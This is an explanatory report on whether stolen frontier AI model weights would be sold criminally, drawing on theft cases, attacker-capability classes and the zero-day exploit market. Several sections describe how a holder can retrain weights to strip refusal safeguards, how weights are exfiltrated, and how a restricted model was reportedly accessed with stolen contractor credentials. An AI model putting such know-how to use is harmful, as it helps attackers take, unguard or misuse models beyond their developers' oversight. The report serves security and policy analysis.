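# Whether Stolen Frontier Model Weights Would Be Sold in Criminal Markets

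## What would someone who stole a frontier model's weights have?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The weights hold what the model learned in training and determine how it turns a request into an answer. The companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. But anyone who can read the file can copy it, and a thief with a copy could run the model, give the weights away or try to sell them. Criminals already trade in stolen data, attack code and access to company networks. It is unclear whether they would also trade in stolen weights, and hard to find out, because nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model whose developer kept the weights private.

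### What the file gives

Training software has the model predict the next word in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. Doing this over trillions of words is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights can fit on a portable drive, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Moving that much data out of a guarded network is still conspicuous, and RAND counted file size among the defender's few advantages.

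Running a finished model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. It costs very little per answer. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words), or less than a cent per thousand words of output. That figure holds only if the machines are already available. A frontier model needs many accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that run large models, and a thief has to buy, rent or steal access to them.

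A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a stolen model would have to compete with free ones that are not far behind it.

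Open-weight models also best show what a thief would gain, because their users already have the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, taken from earlier work, that set downloadable weights apart. The two that matter most here are that the developer can no longer withdraw access and can no longer monitor or moderate use. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log it, refuse it, close the account or retire the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy on someone else's hardware. Sites that host models can take a listing down, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users, but this doesn't affect copies on private disks. Anyone with a full copy of the weights (a holder, as distinct from someone who only uses a model that a holder runs) can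 keep using the model for as long as the file and the machines last.

A holder can also remove the model's safeguards. Commercial models refuse dangerous requests partly because developers train their weights to do so, and further training can weaken or undo this. Separate software on the developer's servers also screens requests and answers, but a thief who took only the weights would not have it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a protection that is harder to remove, because a holder has to put the missing knowledge back. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times better than defences that developers add afterwards. Filtering can also deprive the model of useful abilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that retraining and serving the largest models takes substantial computing power and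 skill, so at the frontier this danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But once one of them has retrained a model, others can copy the altered file as easily as the original, so one round of retraining can supply many users with an unguarded model.

### What it lacks

A thief with only the weights would still need software that loads them in the right arrangement and spreads the work over many chips. That requires knowing the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND did not expect this to be much of an obstacle, because the architecture is a far smaller secret than the weights, more people know it, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Running the model well would be harder. Developers put a great deal of private engineering into making inference fast and cheap, and into the surrounding programs that let a model search, write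 code or carry out long tasks. The thief would have to rebuild these or use public substitutes, without documentation or help from the developer. The stolen model would probably work, but more slowly and at a higher cost than the developer's own service.

The holder of a stolen copy also gets none of the developer's later fixes or better models. New frontier models come out every few months, so the copy soon falls behind.

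The file also doesn't contain the knowledge of how to make the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights from "algorithmic insights", its term for training methods, ways of preparing data and efficiency techniques. Weights give a thief immediate capability with no further research, whereas insights provide none immediately but can improve every model the thief later trains. Weights reveal some of these insights, but probably not many. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, argues that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", unless the developer trained the model on its own internal papers. Banerjee adds that a thief able to reach the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well. A seller might therefore have both weights and insights to offer, and a buyer who builds AI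 models could well want the insights more.

The stolen weights may contain a hidden way to identify them. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to give a particular response only after a secret passphrase. If the stolen model later turned up as a public service, the developer could type the phrase and recognise the model as its own. It could not run this test if the thief used the model only in private.

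### How a criminal might sell it

Criminal sales of digital goods take three main forms. The simplest is a public listing, in which the seller posts an offer on an underground forum or its own website, with a description, a price or an invitation to bid, and perhaps a sample. Criminals already sell AI access this way. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes a site named Poison Claude, which pools accounts with free promotional credit and resells access to Claude models at 5–15% of the official price. Its customers lose access when the accounts end, whereas a buyer of weights would get the model itself. A public listing reaches the most buyers, but security companies and police read the same forums, so the developer would soon hear of the theft.

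A private deal through a broker avoids that. Several kinds of broker already work between thieves and customers. Access brokers break into organisations and sell the way in to other criminals, and exploit brokers buy attack code from its writers and resell it, often to governments. A broker handling weights would approach a few customers it already knew, show them some proof that the file was real, and take a share of the price. Few people would learn of the sale, and even the developer might not. But the seller would depend on the broker's contacts and honesty.

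The last form is an auction on a leak site, a website where an extortion group names its victims and publishes or auctions their files. The group usually tries first to get the victim to pay to keep the files private. The auction puts pressure on the victim and gives the group another way to make money if the victim refuses. An auction notice for a frontier model would therefore be weak evidence of demand, since the group might post one without expecting any outside bids.

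In all three cases the seller still has the file afterwards. Economists call such a good non-rival, meaning that one person can have it without leaving less for anyone else. A buyer who wants the only copy must ask for an exclusive sale, in which the seller promises to deal with nobody else and to delete the remaining copies. The buyer has no obvious way to check that the seller has kept the promise.

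### Why it matters who the thief is

RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" by the people, time and money behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes.

| Class | Comparable effort | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
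| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on minor targets |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
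| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with the resources of a state | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | The few most important operations of the most capable states |

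These classes describe attackers' means but not their motives, though the two are related to some extent. An intelligence service that spends millions on stealing a model presumably wants to use it or learn from it, and has little need for the money from a sale. Selling would also put the model in other hands and raise the chance of exposure. Banerjee considers a state selling to other states, but doubts that there is much money in it. North Korea is the obvious exception, since its hackers steal on a large scale to fund the government.

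Attackers in OC3 have more reason to sell. A criminal gang steals for income. An employee who steals the weights probably has no data centre to run them in, so selling may be the only way to make money from them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about insights, which a thief without the computing power to use them might sell to somebody better equipped. The likelihood of a sale therefore depends a good deal on whether OC3 attackers can get the weights. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, according to Bengio and colleagues, while others have made no public commitment on security. The specialists whom Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted for *AI Security Priorities* were more worried about states, and ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage as the most important priority in AI security.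 If they are right about who is most likely to succeed, the most likely thieves are states, which have the least reason to sell.

That may be less true than it was in 2024. RAND's budgets count human experts, and AI models now do part of an expert's work. Banerjee thought AI was very unlikely to help weak attackers enough for them to steal a leading company's weights. In April 2026 Anthropic described its restricted model Mythos as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, which makes his judgement look less reliable.

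### The record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have followed by early December 2026. Weights have also got out in other ways. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irretrievably. Meta had given its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within days somebody posted it for anyone to download. The French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked after an employee of an early customer put it online. In both cases, someone to whom the developer had supplied the file gave it away free.

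Several incidents in 2026 came close in one respect or another:

- In April, Davies (2026), in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*, described how unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos. They got in with the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and located the model with the help of details from a data breach at another company. They used Mythos where it was, and no report says that they copied the weights.
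- In January, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential AI documents to a personal account over roughly a year, according to the US Department of Justice. An insider had taken valuable material over a long period, but it was paper knowledge and not a model.
- In September, three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of large-scale distillation, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) recounts. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. The firms' targets included Claude and GPT models, and the method requires no stolen file.

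Thieves have also taken lesser models and AI companies' code.

The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, and such intruders often go undiscovered for years, so a state could be holding stolen weights now without outsiders knowing. A forum listing or leak-site auction has to attract attention to work. The absence of a confirmed one is therefore fairly good evidence that no such sale has taken place, but a quiet deal through a broker could have escaped notice.

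There is no known sale of stolen frontier model weights, so anyone judging how likely one is must rely on comparisons. The closest are with goods that criminals are known to sell: stolen AI models of less value, company source code, access to networks and AI accounts, and zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Like source code, stolen weights are a company's secret in a file, and like an exploit, they give the buyer a capability. Unlike either, they can't be used without a great deal of expensive hardware.

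## What have criminals done with the AI models and code they have stolen?

In 2026 criminal groups took AI models, or related code, from at least three companies: the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the French AI developer Mistral, and Fireworks AI, which runs models for other firms. None of the material was a frontier model, but these cases come closest to showing what criminals do with such files. No buyer is publicly known in any of them.

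### Novo Nordisk's research models

FulcrumSec, an extortion group that appeared in October 2025, steals data and threatens to publish it, but does not lock its victims' computers as ransomware gangs do. In June 2026 it announced that it had spent more than two months inside the networks of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, and had copied about 1.3 terabytes of data. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that 1.06 terabytes of this was AI material. The group said it took 33 trained models and 75 datasets, all from the company's accounts on Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share models.

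The stolen models were research tools. The group released three of them as samples: one that treats chemical structures as a language, one for images of cells, and one for chemicals and peptides that Novo Nordisk had built around its own internal data. According to figures in Jungco (2026), *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Confirms Security Incident After $25M Hacker Demand*, nearly half a terabyte of the stolen data was microscope images of cells. That leaves less than 0.6 terabytes for all the models and the other datasets together, under a third of the size of a single model with a trillion weights.

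FulcrumSec first demanded a ransom of $25 million. It wrote to Novo Nordisk executives at the start of June, and says the company replied on 3 June, asking for particular files as proof. Novo Nordisk disclosed the break-in on 11 June, and the group says the company then stopped responding and refused to pay. On 16 June FulcrumSec published 264 gigabytes of files on its website but held back most of the AI data. It was also "exploring private sales" of data on certain drugs and other internal data, according to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal.

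The group had considered selling the AI material, but it later published the rest of it in a second release, called Stage 2, that anyone could download for free. Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare providers, described the contents as 30 models, 70 datasets and the cell images, about 1.05 terabytes in all.

FulcrumSec has given two reasons for this. In June it told Reuters that it would rather publish than sell, because publishing better deters future victims from refusing to pay. That makes sense for a group that plans to extort more companies. A public release shows those companies what happens if they refuse, which a private sale would not, so the group may recover in later ransoms what it gives up by not selling. The reasoning would not apply to someone who expects to steal only once, such as an employee who steals a model.

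The group gave its second reason with Stage 2. It claimed to have had "a good deal of interest" from Chinese buyers, but said that after talking to friends it had decided not to let a laboratory in Suzhou save itself ten years of research for "a few million dollars". This is harder to believe, because the lab can download the published files like anyone else. Publishing only denies it a lead over its competitors. FulcrumSec does seem to have some scruples, or at least to want people to think so, since it withheld personal records and data on the software that runs factory machinery, and called this harm reduction. But a seller whose buyers had backed out might well tell the same story, because it makes the group look principled and the goods desirable.

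The "few million dollars" is weak evidence of a price, because nobody has named a bidder or produced a bid. The figure may be only the group's guess at what a buyer would have paid. It is also unclear what any buyers wanted. They may have been after the drug data that the group had talked of selling in June, which a competitor could use without knowing anything about AI.

Nearly everything known about the negotiations, including the size of the ransom, comes from FulcrumSec. Novo Nordisk confirmed that intruders had entered a limited number of its systems and copied non-public data, including coded records of patients in clinical trials. It acknowledged claims that the data was online, but its statements in June did not confirm that the data included models, and Reuters could not verify the files. Thomas Willkan of the security firm Lab-1, who has followed the group closely, told Reuters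 that its claims were usually sound. However, the group's account of the talks is inconsistent. It complained online that the company had engaged with it for several weeks before going silent, but the dates it gave Reuters leave only eight days between the first reply and the public disclosure.

The thieves also admitted that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads" and wrote that they would need to consult experts to learn how much competitors might want the weights. A seller who understands so little would struggle to set a price or answer a buyer's questions. Someone selling a stolen chatbot model would have less trouble, because the developer's customers use the model every day and independent testers publish its scores.

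### Mistral's code at $25,000

The Mistral case involved an open offer to sell a model developer's code, but no model. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in software packages that many programmers install, in a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machines it reached. A few days later, an account using the group's name advertised about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories (folders of program code), totaling roughly five gigabytes, on a hacking forum.

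The sellers asked for $25,000, which TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* described as a "BIN", or buy-it-now, price, meaning that the first person to pay it gets the goods. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the price was negotiable and that the sellers invited Mistral itself to buy. They promised to sell to only one buyer, and to release everything for free if none appeared within a week. The offer was partly a ransom demand, because a buyer would have been paying both for the code and to keep it away from everyone else.

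The sellers said the code covered training, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), benchmarking and inference. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* listed some of the names, including "mistral-inference-internal", "mistral-finetune-internal" and "pfizer-rfp-2025", which looks like a bid for a customer's business. The sellers' post had no samples to download. Buyers were expected to confirm that the seller was TeamPCP using notes the group had left in earlier attacks, but this would not verify what was in the files.

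Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system and briefly contaminated some of the packages its customers use. It denied that they had reached its core repositories, and said that its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were untouched. If that is true, the sellers had the less valuable part of Mistral's code. The archive is also very unlikely to have contained a large model, because five gigabytes can hold only about 2.5 billion weights at two bytes each, or 0.25% of a trillion-weight model.

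It is not publicly known whether anyone paid, or whether the group carried out its threat when the week ended. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the group had also listed GitHub's internal source code for sale that month. On 26 August, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being core members of TeamPCP. The police say the group compromised more than a thousand organisations, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026).

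Three weeks after the arrests, a forum post of 17 September titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" again offered Mistral code for sale. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported the next day that the company denied any intrusion into its systems. The files looked a lot like those offered in May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). If they were the same files, the original sellers may never have found a buyer and been trying again. Alternatively, someone may have bought the code in May and been reselling it, or may have picked up a free copy and hoped to find a customer who did not know it was available for free. Only in the first case could the code still have been with the people who stole it, and even then their May offer had failed.

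The low price probably reflects the goods more than the market for AI secrets in general. Mistral gives away the weights of many of its models, so outsiders already have public software for running them. Internal code also goes out of date quickly, and a company that built on it would risk a lawsuit. As the previous section mentioned, a buyer who builds models might want a developer's methods more than its weights. The Mistral listing was a small test of that idea, because code for training and fine-tuning contains some of those methods. But the sellers offered the code without a sample, on a criminal forum where few AI developers would be looking.

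### Incomplete weights at Fireworks AI

Thieves reached model weights at Fireworks AI, and this time the company confirmed it. Fireworks rents computing power to businesses that run and adapt AI models, mostly open-weight ones, and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was using its internal credentials to access customers' accounts. Its first bulletin, three days later, described stolen keys and passwords. At that point, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data.

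A month later, on 9 November, Fireworks published an update, having hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Fireworks said the October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights. Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion. On 24 October, attackers used a breach at an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own workloads and accessed more customer data.

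"Incomplete" could mean that some of a model's files were missing or that the model had not finished training. Developers usually store a large model as a set of files, and a thief with only some of them would have little that worked. A copy saved partway through training would be worth much more, because it runs normally, though less well than the finished version. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the bulletin, uses a word that means "unfinished", which fits the second meaning better. In either case, the weights belonged to customers and were most likely adapted versions of open models. It is uncertain whether the intruders copied them out whole or only had access to them.

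Nobody appears to have offered the weights or the datasets for sale, even though the culprits wanted money. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks blamed a well-known, financially motivated group and linked its activity to LLMjacking, the trade in stolen access to AI models. For a group in that business, the keys were worth more than the weights. A working key gives a customer immediate use of a strong model at the victim's expense. To sell a half-trained model meant for one company's internal purpose, the group would have to find a buyer with the same purpose, and that buyer could probably adapt an open model instead.

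The known harm at other companies also came from stolen keys. On 7 October someone used Fireworks' credentials to read driver data at Uber. Another key, which the coding company Cursor had issued to Fireworks, gave access to a store of records from coding agents. Passwords in those records let an attacker tamper with an extension that Cursor then served to its users for about eleven hours. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intruder did all this. Whoever was responsible used the keys within days or weeks, but the weights have not resurfaced.

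In October, a month before the second bulletin, Fireworks had looked for the evidence but not yet found it, and was apparently not hiding anything. Other companies' early statements that no models were taken, including Mistral's, may also need revising once investigators have gone through the logs.

### Models that escaped and spread free of charge

Well before 2026, three models leaked and spread, and no one is known to have asked for money for them. NovelAI, a small company that sold subscriptions for AI-written stories and AI-made pictures, lost its image model in October 2022. Intruders broke into its code repositories, and an archive with the source code and the model's weights was soon circulating through file-sharing networks. Hobbyists ran the model on home graphics cards and blended its weights into new models. The thieves gave the model away even though there was clearly some demand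 for it, since NovelAI's customers were paying to use it.

The other two are the LLaMA and Mistral leaks of 2023 and 2024. In both, people with legitimate access gave the files away. LLaMA spread through a file-sharing link on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but many people already had them. An anonymous user uploaded the Mistral model to Hugging Face under the name Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described it as a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. He did not press for its removal and half-jokingly suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

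People who leak models like these seem to want the approval of other enthusiasts, or to believe that the models should be free. They matter to sellers mainly as competition. A seller needs to be the only source of a model, or one of very few, and anyone else with a copy can end that overnight by giving it away. The more people who have access to a model's weights, the more likely it is that someone will leak them.

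| Case | What got out | Asking price | Known offers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, 2026 | About 30 research models and 70 datasets, with other company data | $25 million ransom for everything; no public sale price | Chinese interest at "a few million dollars", on the thieves' word alone | Thieves published the models free |
| Mistral, 2026 | About 450 code repositories; no known weights | $25,000, negotiable, one buyer | None known | No known buyer; similar files on sale again in September |
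| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Customers' keys, datasets and incomplete weights | None known | None known | No known sale of weights |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Image model and source code | None known | None known | Spread free |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Language models meant for researchers | None known | None known | Spread free |
| Miqu, 2024 | Compressed copy of an older language model | None known | None known | Spread free |

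### What carries over to a frontier model

The prices in these cases are weak evidence of what frontier weights would sell for. Novo Nordisk's models are useful to perhaps a few dozen drug developers, some of which would not buy stolen goods, and the $25 million was for keeping a whole company's secrets private. Mistral's $25,000 was for code. None of these models would have given a criminal a powerful new tool, whereas a frontier model can write software and find security flaws, and some buyers might pay for that alone. A current frontier model also has an advantage over free models, which Miqu, already old when it leaked, did not have. That advantage would last less than a year if open-weight models keep improving at their present pace.

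NovelAI's model ran on a home computer, and hobbyists soon had compressed versions of LLaMA running on laptops, which gave the leakers a large and grateful audience. Because very few people could run a trillion-weight model at home, releasing one would please fewer enthusiasts, and a seller would have fewer potential customers.

The thieves' behaviour is a better guide, because a gang that stole frontier weights might well be one of these groups or a similar one. FulcrumSec went to the victim first and considered outside buyers only afterwards. TeamPCP invited its victim to bid alongside everyone else. Both threatened to release what they had stolen for free, and FulcrumSec did so. A frontier developer whose weights were stolen by such a group would probably receive a payment demand before the weights were listed for sale, and it could not count on the thieves to keep them private if it refused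 to pay.

Six cases is a small sample, however, and they became public only because the thieves advertised, the victim had to notify its customers, or the files turned up online. They are therefore much weaker evidence about private sales than about public offers.

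## Why do zero-day exploits sell for millions, and do weights share the reasons?

None of the thieves who took AI models or code in 2026 is known to have found a buyer. Zero-day exploits have sold for decades, and some buyers offer millions of dollars for a single set of attack code. Only some of the reasons for these high prices apply to weights.

### What the money buys

A zero-day exploit works even on a fully updated device. Modern phones have several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits: one to run code inside an app such as a browser, another to break out of the closed-off area where the app runs, and another to take control of the whole phone. The most expensive chains are "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to tap anything. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) warns that people often confuse the prices of a bare flaw, a single working component,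 a full chain and the access a chain provides.

Much of the money comes from governments, which want to read the messages of spies, suspects and political opponents. The US National Security Agency alone had a budget of $25.1 million for such purchases in 2013, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026). Surveillance companies also buy exploits and build them into products for police forces and intelligence services. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) uses leaked emails to reconstruct the purchases of one such company, the Italian firm Hacking Team. Many sellers dealt only with governments and turned the firm away, so it had to rely on small, little-known suppliers. According to Ellis's paraphrase of an interview with Mark Dowd, co-founder of the exploit developer Azimuth Security, his company took new customers only when existing ones it trusted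 introduced them.

A seller who is unknown to buyers therefore needs a broker to find a customer, check the exploit and keep the seller's identity secret. Ellis reports that Maor Shwartz, founder of the brokerage Q-recon, disclosed a commission of 15% on sales to governments and 17% on sales to companies. His firm tested an exploit for about two weeks before any payment, then spread the payments over three to six months.

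The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) gives typical broker terms as half the price up front, a quarter after 30 days if nobody has discovered the flaw, and the last quarter after another 30 days. Hacking Team paid one of its suppliers in roughly the same split and had three days to test the first exploit it bought from him, according to a case study that Misovic (2015) reposted to a mailing list. Instalments make the seller share the risk that the software's maker will fix the flaw. They also discourage the seller from offering the exploit to many others, since each additional user makes discovery more likely.

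For the same reason, buyers pay extra to be the only customer. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records that in April 2026 a seller on a criminal forum offered an iPhone exploit chain for $17,000 to a single buyer, or for $900 to $3,000 to each of several. The exclusive price was about six to nineteen times the shared price. The chain may well have been fake, because brokers offer hundreds of times more for one that works as the seller described.

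### The price lists, and the effect of AI

Several brokers publish the prices they offer. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compiled public price lists as of early 2026, and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* covered the largest recent programme, which Crowdfense announced in 2024. *Treasury sanctions Russian zero-day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026) mentions a newer firm, Advance Security Solutions.

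| Broker | Highest published offers | Date of offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense (UAE) | $9 million for a zero-click phone chain delivered by text message | 2024 | SecurityWeek |
| Crowdfense (UAE) | $5–7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, $5 million for Android, $2–3 million for Chrome | 2024 programme, on its list in early 2026 | Trend Micro |
| Operation Zero (Russia) | $20 million for phone exploits | 2023 | SecurityWeek |
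| Operation Zero (Russia) | $4 million for a full chain targeting the messaging app Telegram | 2025 | SecurityWeek |
| Advance Security Solutions (UAE and Uzbekistan) | $20 million | 2025 | *Treasury sanctions Russian zero-day broker accused of buying exploits* |

Zerodium, once the best-known broker, offered up to $2.5 million for an exploit and appears to have since closed. ForkLog attributes its decline to richer competitors and to quicker updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the life of exploits.

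A broker's list price is the maximum for the best exploits, and most sellers get much less. It is also an advertisement, so a broker has a reason to name a large figure even if it rarely pays one. Some lists may instead understate what brokers pay. Operation Zero's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, said in 2023 that his competitors were probably paying more than their outdated lists showed.

AI has greatly increased the supply of newly found flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws AI found let an attacker run code remotely. Criminals want this kind most. It accounted for 34% of the zero-day exploits on offer in the forum adverts that the Russian security company BI.ZONE studied from January to October 2026, according to *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка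 0-day* (Antipov, 2026). Building an exploit has also become quicker. The security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build a working exploit chain that combines three flaws in Google Chrome in six days, according to *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, 2026). The headline gives the chain's value as $250,000.

In theory, AI models could push exploit prices either way. They make exploits cheaper to develop, but software makers also use them to find and fix flaws, so the exploits that still work become scarcer. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026), who runs the security firm Margin Research, coins the term "half-day" for an exploit in software that AI models search so heavily that a buyer has to expect the exploit to stop working early. She thinks the market for half-days could swing quickly between glut and shortage.

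Published prices don't show a change yet. Crowdfense offered up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits in early 2026, the same as in 2024. This is weak evidence because most of the flood came later and brokers rarely update their lists. According to Antipov, the forum trade was still brisk in 2026, and some deals closed in under six hours. If AI does lower what buyers pay, the first signs may be smaller advances and longer waits for the remaining instalments, which outsiders seldom see.

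### How long an exploit lasts

How much a buyer will pay for an exploit, even into the millions, depends on how long it is likely to keep working. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND measured this in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that they obtained from an unnamed private group of exploit developers. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, and in a typical year outsiders independently found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws. If that rate held steady, outsiders would have found and disclosed only about a third of the stock after seven years.

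A government that bought an exploit in those years could therefore expect to keep it for a long time and share it with very few other owners. The small number of owners is less certain, because Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that became public, and another government might have found the same flaw and kept quiet. Ellis quotes both figures but thinks they almost certainly overstate how long an exploit lasts in 2026. The developers also had to keep adapting their exploits to new versions of the software. Ellis considers this upkeep the most underestimated cost in the trade. On well-defended targets, it can exceed the original cost of finding and developing the exploit within 12 to 18 months.

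### An insider who sold his employer's exploits

Peter Williams's case is the best-documented sale of stolen exploits, and it resembles an employee stealing model weights. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant develops exploits for the US government and its close allies. It kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had almost unlimited access and carried the code out on a portable device.

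Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* describes the contracts. In April 2022 Williams wrote to Operation Zero under the name John Taylor and agreed a price of $240,000 for a first item, with more to come once the broker had confirmed that it worked. In September 2023 Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits to $20 million, and two months later Williams agreed to sell it a second item for $2 million. The price of the eighth and last item, in June 2025, was $500,000, split into $300,000 that month and two later payments of $100,000. The contracts also promised him money for updates, such as a version that got around a software maker's patch.

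The eight contracts were worth up to $4 million, and Williams received $1.3 million of that, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Ellis divides the $1.3 million by eight to get a "clearing price" of about $162,000 per exploit and contrasts it with the advertised $20 million. The comparison is a little unfair, since Williams was still owed money when the FBI caught him, and some of the items may have been parts of an exploit chain. Still, he took a large risk for less than his legitimate pay from Trenchant, which was more than $2.25 million over the same three years.

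He had told the FBI that two of the eight items were worth about $35 million, and prosecutors put the company's loss at more than that in the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. A thief's proceeds can be a small fraction of what the goods are worth to their owner, so a frontier model's training cost of hundreds of millions of dollars is a poor guide to its price on a criminal market.

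The theft went on for more than three years. When the FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, the company put Williams in charge of the internal investigation and fired an innocent subordinate as a result. Williams kept selling even after he learned that a different broker, in South Korea, was reselling code he had sold to the Russians. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Zero Day reports that a later ruling raised his restitution to $11.3 million, less than the $35 million prosecutors had sought.

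On the day the Justice Department announced the sentence, the US government imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk, Operation Zero, several associates, and Advance Security Solutions, whose founder had worked with Operation Zero. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* describes this as the first use of a law against the theft of American trade secrets. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes the Treasury as saying that Operation Zero had passed the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reports that the Treasury also said some of the broker's customers had used its exploits in ransomware attacks. Neither statement names the customers, so it is unclear whether Trenchant's tools reached ransomware gangs.

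### Coruna's path from spies to thieves

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) shows more clearly how expensive tools reach criminals. Coruna is a kit of 23 exploits that form five complete chains against iPhones running iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. Its code contains detailed comments in native English, and some of its techniques were not public.

Google first caught parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it on selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code in many hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only certain iPhone users in a particular area. By the end of the year, a financially motivated group in China had put the kit on many fake financial and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited, regardless of location, to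 steal the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. The group also carelessly put a test version online with the exploits unscrambled, from which Google learned their internal names and the name of the kit.

In January 2024, Apple fixed one of the main flaws that Coruna exploited, more than a year before Google first saw anyone use the kit. By then Coruna could not break into an up-to-date iPhone, and a government would have paid much less for it. It was still useful to thieves, who needed only some of their visitors to have out-of-date iPhones.

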